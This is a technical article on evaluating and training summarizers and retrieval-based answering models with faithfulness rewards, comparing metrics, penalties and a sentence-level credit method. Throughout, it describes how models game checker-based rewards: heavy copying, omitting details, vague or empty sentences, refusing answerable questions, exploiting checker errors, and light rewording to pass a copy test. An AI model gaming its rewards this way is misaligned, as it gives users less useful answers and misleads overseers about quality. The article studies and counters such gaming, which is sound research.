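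The analogy supports looking at both numbers, but it doesn't justify this average. Recall counts only relevant documents, so irrelevant results never raise it. MINT, however, is raised by any wording that differs from the source, including invented facts. Text D says the bridge "will reopen before june", and the words that make it false also raise its MINT. A closer counterpart to recall would count new wording only in summaries that the source supports. Also, many readers don't need new wording, whereas nearly every search user wants both precision and recall.

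Researchers usually combine precision and recall with a harmonic mean, which would give the pure copier a score of zero. But it would reward the strong discount on CNN/DailyMail even more. With the same two-to-one weights, the discount would raise the score from 38 to 75.

The combined score works better when systems copy similar amounts. Dreyer and colleagues also compared five systems on CNN/DailyMail, using human judgements of 600 summaries per system. The last column of the table below compares each system with BART's 2021 trend line at the same MINT.

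| System | MINT | Judged faithful | Combined score | Distance from BART's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 16.8 | 91.2% | 66.4 | +0.1 |
| BertSum | 14.1 | 90.0% | 64.7 | −1.9 |
| Pointer-generator | 5.5 | 92.5% | 63.5 | −2.0 |
| AbsRL | 18.9 | 81.5% | 60.6 | −9.0 |
| BottomUp | 17.2 | 67.3% | 50.6 | −23.7 |

The pointer-generator network ranks first on faithfulness alone, but third by both the combined score and distance from the trend line. These two methods also rank the other systems in the same order. The pointer-generator's distance from the line is the least certain, because its MINT score is below the range the line covers.

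These rankings rely on human judgements. If FactCC scores faithfulness instead, AbsRL moves from fourth place to first and BART falls to fourth. On Multi-News, the question-answering checker QAGS measured a smaller drop in faithfulness from rewording than human judges did. With QAGS, the strongest discount gives a higher combined score than rewarding copying does, but with human judgements it gives a lower one.

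### Why percentage changes don't settle it

Some researchers compare the gain in faithfulness with the loss in abstractiveness. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called lookahead. At every step, the program takes the five most likely next words, completes a summary from each, and gives a bonus to words whose completed summary closely matches the source. The matching score compares numerical representations of the words in the two texts, so copied wording scores well.

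On 200 XSum articles, annotators found no factual error in 43.5% of BART's ordinary summaries and 56.5% of those written with lookahead. That is a relative increase of 29.89%, while MINT fell by 7.27% in relative terms. Wan and colleagues conclude that the gain is about four times as large as the loss.

That ratio depends on where the two scales start. The percentage change is large for faithfulness because it started low, and small for MINT because it started high. If MINT started at about 80, as it did for BART on XSum in the study by Dreyer and colleagues, it fell by about 6 points while faithfulness rose by 13, a ratio closer to two than to four. If we instead measure unfaithful summaries and overlap with the source, unfaithful summaries fell by 23% and overlap rose by 29%, so the loss looks larger than the gain.

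BART's trend line on XSum gives a rough estimate of how much faithfulness the same extra copying would have brought without lookahead, which none of these ratios shows. The line's slope is 0.36, so a 6-point change in MINT corresponds to about 2 points of faithfulness. Copying therefore leaves about 11 of the 13 points unexplained, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. The line comes from a different study with different annotators, but it suggests that lookahead does improve faithfulness.

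Wan and colleagues also tried basing a quarter of the bonus on MINT. On XSum, this made the summaries more abstractive but slightly less faithful. Varying that share would produce a trend line for lookahead that could be compared with BART's at different levels of copying.

### Choosing a method

| Method | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control curve | The researcher can retrain the model, or prompt it to copy different amounts | Weak controls make a new system look good |
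| Trend line | The researcher can change the probabilities of the next word | Strong discounts may force poor wording, and extrapolation is unreliable |
| Combined score | A quick ranking of systems that copy about equally | A different level of copying can raise it without any improvement in the system |
| Both numbers, reported separately | Only finished outputs are available | They settle the comparison only if one system is at least as good on both |

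Reporting both scores is enough when factual consistency and abstractiveness both improve. Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, trained models to prefer summaries that FactCC accepts. FactCC scores rose by 6 points on XSum and 12 on CNN/DailyMail, and MINT, which measures abstractiveness, rose on both datasets too. They also report the combined score, but any positive weights would show a gain, so it adds nothing here. The bigger doubt is about using FactCC to measure the gain, since it was also used to select the training summaries. The error rate measured by DAE, which was not used in training, fell only from 42.6% to 41.7% on XSum and from 4.9% to 4.1% on CNN/DailyMail.

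If faithfulness rises and abstractiveness falls, the two numbers can't show whether the system has improved. BLooP is one example, and even its gain in faithfulness is uncertain. In the human evaluation, its summaries were more faithful than the ordinary ones for nine of 50 articles and less faithful for four, a difference that could easily be chance. In such cases, a researcher with access to the model should draw a trend line or prompt for controls. Without that access, a researcher can conclude at most that the new system is more faithful and copies more.

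## What a consistency reward changes in a summarizer

Researchers who train a summarizer can measure copying, length and faithfulness throughout training and see which change as the score rises. In the best-documented case, Roit and colleagues trained Google's T5 language models to write summaries that an entailment classifier classifies as supported by the source text.

### The training run

Their largest model had 11 billion parameters and first learned to summarize in the ordinary way, from XSum's reference summaries. Reinforcement learning then ran for 20,000 steps, each of which worked as follows:

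1. The model writes summaries for a batch of articles, picking each word at random according to its probability.
2. The entailment classifier, another 11-billion-parameter T5 model, estimates the probability *p* that each article entails its summary.
3. The program works out the KL penalty for each summary.
4. A second network predicts the reward. Summaries that beat the prediction become more likely, and those that fall short become less likely.

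For the first 5,000 steps, training updated only the second network, because its bad early predictions could have damaged the summarizer. The entailment part of the reward is log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier assigns to the article supporting the summary. It is 0 when *p* is 100%, −0.7 when *p* is 50% and −4.6 when *p* is 1%. The summarizer therefore gains most by replacing summaries that have a very low *p* with ones that have a high *p*.

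Entailment counts nine times as much as staying close to the starting model with the weak penalty, which has a weight α of 0.1, and four times as much with the strong penalty (α = 0.2). The same gain in entailment can therefore offset a move more than twice as far from the starting model under the weak penalty. The two versions also differ in temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The temperature was 1 for the weak penalty and 0.3 for the strong one, so the penalty may not account for all the differences between them.

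### More faithful without much more copying

The table compares the large model before and after reinforcement learning. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per version, and the other measurements cover the whole XSum test set.

| Measure | Before | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts the summary | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters find it fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
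| Raters say it captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that raters found fully supported doubled, a gain of 29 points. The published margins of error, between 5 and 6 points, assume that all 300 judgements are independent, although three raters judging the same summary will often agree. But even if each summary counted only once, the gain would be more than four standard errors.

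Coverage rose by six points because the model dropped a third of its new words, meaning those not found in the article. Multiplying coverage by length shows that new words fell from about 6.7 to 4.4 per summary, while source words fell from about 15.0 to 13.3. Many of the dropped words were probably unsupported names and numbers. Density stayed below 1, so most of the matches were still single words rather than copied passages.

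The small rise in copying can't explain a gain this large. Even on the steepest part of the Gigaword control curve, six points of coverage correspond to only about 4.5 points of faithfulness. Roit and colleagues also tested CLIFF, an earlier summarizer trained to distinguish reference summaries from deliberately corrupted ones. CLIFF copied about as much as the weak-penalty model, with coverage of 73.4% and density of 1.21, but raters found only 28.3% of its summaries fully supported. It is an imperfect control because it is a smaller model.

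How the researchers used the classifier also mattered. They trained another model in the ordinary way after removing the reference summaries that the classifier rejected. Raters found 31.3% of that model's summaries supported, only four points more than without the filtering.

### The errors that remained

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the weak-penalty summaries, while raters accepted 56.6%. Part of this gap reflects the raters' stricter standard, since they were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation from the article. With the weak penalty, the classifier's gain of 31 points was close to the raters' 29. The difference was larger with the strong penalty (19 points versus 12) and with filtering (11 versus 4).

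The classifier also became worse at catching the errors that were left. If it accepted every summary that the raters found supported, its overall scores imply that it also accepted about half of the unsupported summaries before training and 88% afterwards. Those shares would be higher if it rejected some supported summaries. Training had removed many of the errors that the classifier could detect and left the ones it couldn't.

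Roit and colleagues examined the 39 weak-penalty summaries that most raters rejected. In 28 of them, the problem was a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't mention his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts it had learned in its own training. More training on the same reward would not remove such errors.

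A second checker can help detect this problem. The researchers also scored the summaries with Q², a question-answering metric not used in the reward. The Q² score rose from 41.1 to 54.8, a gain less than half as large as the classifier's.

### Leaving things out

A summarizer can also pass an entailment check by making fewer claims. If a source supports a two-part statement, it supports either part alone, so dropping one shouldn't lower the score. (Hedges are an exception, since deleting "may" makes a claim stronger.) In the bridge example, a model could shorten "the council voted to close the river bridge until june" by dropping the date, or replace the whole sentence with "the council made a decision". The source supports all three versions. The last has coverage and density of 0.40, lower than any of the four original bridge texts, so it would look like good abstractive writing on the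 copying measures.

To see what changed during training, Roit and colleagues saved the strong-penalty model every 4,000 steps and had each saved version summarize the same 200 articles. They studied 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed from one version to the next, usually from unsupported to supported. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

| Change to the summary | Cases out of 60 |
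|---|---|
| Dropped a detail, such as a time, place or cause | 27 |
| Changed the main claim | 16 |
| Reworded a detail more generally | 13 |
| Replaced a person, thing or other detail | 8 |

One summary replaced "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth", which is vaguer but still informative. Another originally said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park. The later version left out the reason for the arrests, but it also changed the boy's age from three to four, so the omission may not be why the consistency verdict changed. Omission was probably more common with the weak penalty, which shortened summaries by four words on average, than with the strong penalty, which shortened them by only 1.6.

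Shorter summaries have less room for error. If every word were equally likely to introduce an error, cutting the average length from 21.7 words to 17.7 would raise the share of fully supported summaries from 27% to about 35%. The actual share was 57%, so the model must also have dropped the details most likely to be wrong or stated the remaining ones more accurately.

Training runs with other settings also show that entailment can rise without more copying. At each penalty strength, a higher temperature led to higher entailment scores but lower coverage. The summaries tended to be shorter too.

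In an extreme case, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries about half as long as the references. Entailment scores rose a great deal for this model and for the two larger ones, whose summaries stayed close to their original length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model protects better against this shortening because it assigns a lower probability to uninformative summaries. But size can't be the whole explanation, because another model of the same small size, trained with the weak penalty, wrote summaries averaging 17.7 words in their test results.

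Omission isn't always a fault. Raters found the large model's shorter summaries more concise and more likely to capture the main idea, and XSum's references contain many details that the articles don't support. But these two ratings would miss most harmful omissions. A summary can leave out the reason for an arrest and still capture the main idea, and the conciseness rating penalizes any detail that isn't central. Serious errors can also obscure the main idea, so having fewer of them would by itself raise the main-idea rating somewhat.

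### When the reward comes from human preferences

Four years earlier, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had described training that led to heavy copying. Labellers chose the best of four summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, on the predicted preferences, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did this both with and without first training the model on reference summaries, and judged the accuracy of 30 summaries per dataset themselves. One of the datasets, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts with summaries by their posters.

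| Training | Whole sentences copied: TL;DR | Whole sentences copied: CNN/DailyMail | Accurate summaries: TL;DR | Accurate summaries: CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only | not given | not given | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| References, then preferences | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

When reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on reference summaries, copying stayed low but accuracy barely improved. Without that first stage, the model became accurate by copying. The T5 model in the later study was much larger, and its reward directly measured whether the source supported the summary. These differences may explain why it could become more faithful without copying whole sentences.

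The researchers give two explanations for the copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so labellers who had to penalize inaccuracy would have reinforced the habit. Labellers may also have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, because it is much easier to spot a copied sentence than to check a reworded one. They preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written references for 96% of TL;DR posts and 84% of CNN/DailyMail articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the references, for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. The researchers collected new labels continuously during training, which made it harder to notice and correct the problem.

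The results also show why the starting model matters, since a KL penalty only keeps the trained model close to it. XSum summarizers reword almost everything, so Roit and colleagues started from a model that already tended not to copy. The same reward and penalty could have a different effect on a model that started out extractive.

The method changed little on TL;DR. The classifier already accepted 94.1% of the starting model's summaries, and training raised this to 99.4%. Density rose from 3.86 to 4.14, and length fell from 27.7 words to 26.6.

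### Newer models and rewards

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had BART and three larger language models each write two similar summaries of an article. They kept a pair only if two checkers agreed on which summary was more consistent, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization instead of using checker scores directly as rewards. In earlier experiments with direct rewards, models often lost their existing abilities unless both the model and the checker were large.

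On XSum, BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 86.1 to 88.7. AlignScore is a checker that wasn't used in the training. But when GPT-4o-mini compared overall quality on 500 articles, it preferred the trained Llama model's summary to the untrained model's only 42% of the time. All three larger models also lost this comparison on TL;DR. In its explanations, GPT-4o-mini said the summaries it preferred had more detail, some of which Ye and colleagues argue was unnecessary. Their main results don't include length or copying, so we can't tell from them how much of BART's gain came from either.

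Studies of models that answer from memory give better evidence on omission, because they count correct and incorrect claims separately. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 models a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This reward favours omission, because a model can't contradict a page by saying nothing. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the missing claims were wrong. Measured by length alone, this would have looked like a serious loss of content.

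The result depended on the weight of the KL penalty. At a weight of 0.001, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, and tripling the weight prevented this. But Pham and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a KL penalty fails to stop a model from exploiting a reward with occasional very large errors.

Counting correct claims is not enough either, because a model can add facts that nobody asked for. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward

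*F* / (*T* + 1)

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. They expected a reward for precision alone to produce short answers, but supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer while unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The formula itself may explain this. The extra 1 avoids division by zero, but it also favours longer answers, since one correct claim scores 0.5 and 30 correct claims score 0.97.

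The added facts didn't make the answers better. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and adding a reward for more supported claims reduced this to 36.9%. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and many correct facts about immigration law. Replacing the reward for more supported claims with one for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with almost as many supported claims as under the precision reward.

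Training can reward summarizers for completeness more directly, because the source contains the facts a summary might include. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a language model listed the claims in a doctor-patient conversation. The reward for a clinical note was its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports) with recall (the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains). A note with just one of 30 claims has perfect precision but an F1 score of 0.06. Training raised precision from 84% to 90% and recall from 65% to 69%. *ASCRIBE* (2026) also rewards both support and completeness in clinical notes.

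Rewarding recall as well as precision stops the model from raising its score by leaving things out, but it can still do so by copying. A summary that repeated the whole conversation would have almost perfect precision and recall. *SUMONE* (2026), a method for summarizing an AI agent's past activity, therefore subtracts a penalty for length from a reward that combines the two. A short summary made of well-chosen copied sentences would still score well, so researchers need to measure copying separately.

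### What to log during training

Researchers should set aside some articles before training begins and list the key facts that a good summary of each should contain. At regular intervals, the model should summarize these articles with the same decoding settings, so that they can record:

- the entailment score and the KL penalty separately, since their sum can hide a change in either
- the score from a second checker that plays no part in the reward
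- coverage, density and the share of whole sentences copied
- length, and the numbers of supported and unsupported claims
- the share of the listed key facts that each summary contains
- human judgements of support for a sample of summaries from the start, middle and end of training
- examples in which the checker's verdict changed between two saved versions

They should plot the spread of these values as well as the averages. If a tenth of a model's 22-word summaries shrink to three words, the average length falls by only about two words.

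The table shows the pattern to expect from each change in the model when the entailment score is rising. A real training run may combine several of these changes.

| Change in the model | Coverage and density | Length | Key facts | Human-judged support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies more passages | Both rise, density most | Steady or longer | Steady | Rises |
| Drops details | Little change, or a small rise in coverage | Falls | Fall if the details matter | Rises |
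| Becomes vaguer | Steady or lower | Steady or shorter | Fall | Rises |
| Adds minor facts | Depends on the wording | Rises | Steady | Rises |
| Exploits the checker's errors | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Steady or falls |
| Writes more accurately | Steady | Steady | Steady or rise | Rises |

The weak-penalty run on XSum mostly fits the pattern expected when a model drops details. Its summaries were shorter and had slightly higher coverage, and human judges found them much better supported by the source. Counting key facts would have shown whether the missing details mattered.

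Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop training. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped if performance on any of their general-ability tests fell by more than 10%. A summarization project could set similar limits on how many key facts are lost and how much density rises. It could then choose among the saved versions within those limits by having people judge whether the source supports the summaries. Choosing by the reward would favour the versions that had best learned to exploit the checker's mistakes.

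## Rewarding supported answers without paying for copying

The XSum summarizer rarely copied to begin with, so its support reward had little copying to reinforce. Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents usually start out copying much more. Pham and colleagues trained such systems on a support reward, recorded how the systems earned it, and tested several ways to avoid rewarding copying.

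### The task and the training methods

The model receives a question and one to five retrieved passages, and writes an answer of several sentences. The prompt requires the model to use its own words rather than copy, to add nothing from outside the passages, and to say so if they don't contain the answer. The reward is the share of the answer's sentences that the passages support. A sentence counts as supported if the checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, gives at least a 50% probability that the passages support it.

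Two of the four models were from the Qwen3.5 family and two from the Llama 3 family, with 3 to 9 billion parameters each. They were trained on 2,850 questions from ASQA and 839 from RAGTruth. They were tested on both of these datasets and on three not used in training: ClapNQ, ELI5 (requests for simple explanations) and ExpertQA (questions from specialists).

Most of the training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same question:

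1. The model writes eight answers to one question.
2. The checker gives each answer its reward.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which is the reward minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation.
4. Training makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

The group average replaces the second network that predicted rewards in the XSum training.

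Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead. For each pair it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(preferred) / *p*₀(preferred)) − log(*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected))])

where *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ the probability under the starting model, β a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Here the starting model wrote both answers, and the preferred one had the higher support reward.

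### What the models learned

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA after each kind of training.

| Training | Support reward | Exact match | Length in words | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
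| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
| DPO, copy-matched pairs | 90.4% | 43.8% | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

A word counts as copied if it is part of a verbatim match of at least five words. An empty sentence is one of the model's own sentences that the checker would accept with only the question as evidence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives empty sentences as a share of the model's own sentences that are supported. An answer counts as a refusal if the model declines to answer in every sentence. Exact match is the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the text.

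Plain GRPO almost reached the maximum reward, but the answers got much worse. The share of copied words nearly doubled, even though the model copied fewer words, because it wrote far fewer of its own. Multiplying the share by the answer length gives about 29 copied words per answer before training and 10 afterwards, while the model's own words fell from about 45 to 4. After training, 81% of answers contained no sentence of the model's own.

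Llama-3.1-8B reached an even higher reward, 99.8%, but its exact match dropped to 0.5%. Its copied share fell from 45.5% to 4.6% because it learned to reply with sentences like "A film was made", so monitoring copying alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Why the penalties moved the problem

A KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. In the two Llama models, copying rose despite the same penalty.

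The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copied share from the reward. For Qwen3.5-9B, the multiple was 0.071, the difference between the rates at which the checker marked copied sentences and the model's own sentences as supported. With this penalty, a copied sentence receives no more reward, on average, than one in the model's own words.

Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model learned to refuse questions instead. A refusal copies nothing and makes only one claim, so it can earn the full reward. If the reward is an average over answers, the checker must have accepted at least 88% of the refusals, since the other answers could have contributed no more than 35.5 of the 92 points. Refusals also explain most of the other changes in that row. The checker can accept a refusal without seeing the passages, so refusals probably make up most of the empty sentences. If refusals contain none of the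 expected answers, exact match on the questions the model still answered was about 57%, higher than before training.

Some of those refusals were right. But across the four models and five datasets, 47% of the refusals by models trained with the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least partly. The two Llama models refused less often and wrote shorter answers instead.

In the copy-matched version of DPO, the two answers in each pair differed by at most two percentage points in copying and one sentence in length. This version lowered exact match the least, but its answers became 14 words shorter and copying still rose. One likely reason copying rose is that matching controls only exact runs of five or more words. Pham and colleagues took the sentences that did not count as copied and sorted them by similarity to the nearest passage sentence. The checker accepted 91%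 of the most similar third and 75% of the least similar third. A preferred answer can therefore be closer to its source than the rejected one even when both have the same copied share.

Ye and colleagues found another benefit of pairing similar texts. BART's AlignScore on XSum was 86.6 when the two summaries in a pair were 94% similar on average, but 72.0 when they were 35% similar. Similar pairs probably make it easier to learn which small differences affect support.

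Another weakness of GRPO is that it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues checked whether GRPO would make each sentence in the untrained models' answers more or less likely. Excluding sentences it would push neither way, it would make 72% of copied sentences more likely, along with 76% of the supported, non-empty sentences the models wrote themselves and 59% of the empty ones. Training on these advantages can therefore barely distinguish good writing from copying.

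### Scoring each sentence separately

Authored-sentence credit, the remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, keeps GRPO but changes which sentences earn a reward and what the program compares them with:

1. The model writes eight answers, and the program splits them into sentences.
2. A sentence gets no credit if at least half of its words are copied.
3. The checker reads each remaining sentence with only the question as evidence. If it accepts the sentence, the credit is again zero.
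4. The checker reads the sentence with the passages and estimates the probability *p* that they support it. The credit is 1 + log₂ *p* if *p* is above 0.5, and otherwise zero.
5. The program subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation.
6. Training makes the words of each sentence more or less likely according to that sentence's own result.

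The formula in step 4 gives 0 at *p* = 0.5, 0.68 at *p* = 0.8 and 1 at *p* = 1, so a sentence gets more credit when the checker is more confident. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest credit in its group, so training never makes it more likely relative to the others, whatever else its answer contains.

The bridge example shows the difference. Suppose the question is "what is happening to the river bridge?", the only passage is the source sentence used earlier, and one answer has three sentences of 11 words each:

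- **Copied:** the city council voted on tuesday to close the river bridge
- **Reworded:** councillors have agreed to shut the crossing till june for maintenance
- **Unsupported:** buses will take a much longer route through the old town

Let the checker give these probabilities of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.10, and let it accept a refusal. With a copy penalty of 0.071, the rewards for this answer and three alternatives are:

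| Answer | Plain support | With copy penalty | Authored-sentence credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.67 − 0.071 × 1/3 = 0.64 | 0, 0.68 and 0 |
| Copied sentence only | 1.00 | 1 − 0.071 = 0.93 | 0 |
| Reworded sentence only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| A refusal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Plain support gives the last three answers the same score. The copy penalty scores the copied sentence slightly lower, but it still scores a refusal as high as a good paraphrase. Only authored-sentence credit scores the paraphrase above the other two.

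If the group contains only the first two answers, plain support gives the three-sentence answer an advantage of −1 and the answer with only the copied sentence +1, so training makes the good paraphrase less likely. The copy penalty gives the same advantages, because the copied answer still has the higher reward. With authored-sentence credit, the four sentences have credits of 0, 0.68, 0 and 0, so the paraphrase gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each.

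### How well it worked

The table gives averages over the five datasets before and after training with authored-sentence credit.

| Model | Own sentences unsupported | Supported own sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
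| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate fell by 38% and the median number of supported sentences in the model's own words rose by 46%. The other methods also lowered the error rate, but in 55 of 60 cases the model copied, refused or wrote empty sentences noticeably more often, or wrote much shorter answers.

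The improvements in copying and empty sentences are the least surprising, since the training reward uses the same tests as the measurements. The error rates are stronger evidence because the judge that produced them, Gemma-4-31B, played no part in training. The judge is lenient, though, and counts a sentence as an error only when it rates the sentence as almost certainly unsupported by the passages. The researchers chose this cutoff to fit human labels. Human annotators found more errors than the judge did, but they also found fewer after training. On 250 ELI5 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, they rejected 33.2% of the untrained model's own sentences and 24.8% of the trained model's.

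The rise in supported sentences overstates how much information readers gained, because some of those sentences replace copied ones that contained the same facts. On the datasets with reference answers, coverage of the key points rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, and exact match on ASQA changed by no more than a point. Two language-model judges preferred the trained models' answers 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting a tie as half. Human annotators preferred them in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained models' answers in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The method made the models' own sentences more reliable but didn't make the answers clearly more useful. It still did better than the alternatives, since neither judge preferred any of the other trained models to its untrained version.

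Removing one part of the method at a time shows what each part does. These results are for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five datasets.

| Version | Own sentences unsupported | Supported own sentences | Words copied | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| No test for empty sentences | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21% | 19% |
| One advantage for the whole answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25% | 18% |
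| All supported sentences earn 1 | 3.5% | 3.0 | 21% | 13% |
| Neither test, all supported sentences earn 1 | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 26% |

Without the copy test, the error rate is lower. The model copies more, probably including facts that are hard to reword correctly, so fewer risky sentences count as its own. The last version, which rewards each supported sentence, has an error rate close to the full method's. The two judges preferred the full method's answers to this version's only 51.5% and 51.1% of the time. A team that doesn't mind copying would lose little by choosing this simpler reward.

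### How a model could game it

The copy test only checks for matching words, so light rewording can get a copied sentence past it. Changing three words of the bridge sentence gives "the city council decided on tuesday to shut the river bridge for repairs till june". The test counts this whole sentence as the model's own, although its coverage is still 0.80, because the only run of five matching words, "the river bridge for repairs", is a third of the sentence.

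The trained models had not learned this trick. Of the sentences that counted as their own, 9.2% had a copied share just below the limit, compared with 11.3% before training. Sentences very similar to a passage sentence also became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. But training made only one pass through the questions, and a longer run or a larger model might lead to it. Researchers who use the method should measure similarity with a test that allows for changed words, and keep that test out of the reward.

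A model can also add sentences that are supported but unnecessary. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the trained Qwen3.5-4B gave the relevant rules and then described the choice between a single payment and 30 annual ones. That last sentence can earn full credit because the passage supports it and the question alone does not. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a similar problem in answers written from memory. When they put a much higher weight on the number of supported claims, their model made 88% more of them than before training, but a judge preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time. The reward in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) might fix this, because it credits each part of a response only if that part is correct and necessary.

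A third weakness is that authored-sentence credit gives no reward for refusing, even when the passages don't contain the answer. As a result, the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained ones had rightly refused. In 181 comparisons on such questions, the judge favoured the new answer only 32% of the time. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for correct refusals.

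The remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it breaks | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Extreme changes such as 14-word answers | Qwen models refuse more, Llama models copy more | Repeat any well-rewarded habit of the starting model |
| Copy penalty | Long copied passages | Many more refusals, or shorter answers | Refuse, or change a word every few words |
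| Copy-matched pairs | Preferring an answer because it copies more | Answers shorten and still copy somewhat more | Follow the source closely in runs of under five words |
| Reward for each supported sentence | Good sentences losing out because of bad neighbours | More copying | Copy one sentence at a time |
| Authored-sentence credit | Rewards for copied and empty sentences | Correct refusals | Reword lightly, or add needless facts |

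### Other rewards that address copying

Rewarding new wording is an older alternative to penalizing copying. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) rewarded summaries for their share of novel *n*-grams. Very short summaries could score highly on this, so the reward multiplied that share by the summary's length relative to the human-written reference. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) adds a length penalty to its copy penalty because one model kept writing until it reached the maximum length. Neither the novelty reward nor a copy penalty measures whether the new wording is true to the source, so each needs to be paired with a reward term that does.

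A different approach penalizes only copying from irrelevant passages. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, applied it to the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. With long inputs, models often filled this reasoning with copied text and sometimes ran out of space before answering. The reward was

1 if the answer is correct + 0.1 × overlap with key evidence − 0.3 × overlap with other text

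where overlap is the share of three-word sequences in the reasoning that also occur in that part of the input. Both terms were necessary. On inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3.5-9B averaged 78.5 when trained on correctness alone, 73.4 with only the evidence term added, 72.0 with only the penalty added, and 81.3 with both. Rewarding overlap with the evidence encouraged copying of everything, while the penalty alone discouraged useful copying too.

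This reward requires knowing which passages matter. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues chose one to three passages, then had a language model write a question about them. The same kind of reward could suit tasks like quotation, where a system should copy but has to choose the right text. It wouldn't teach a model to reword, because it rewards matching words from the key evidence.

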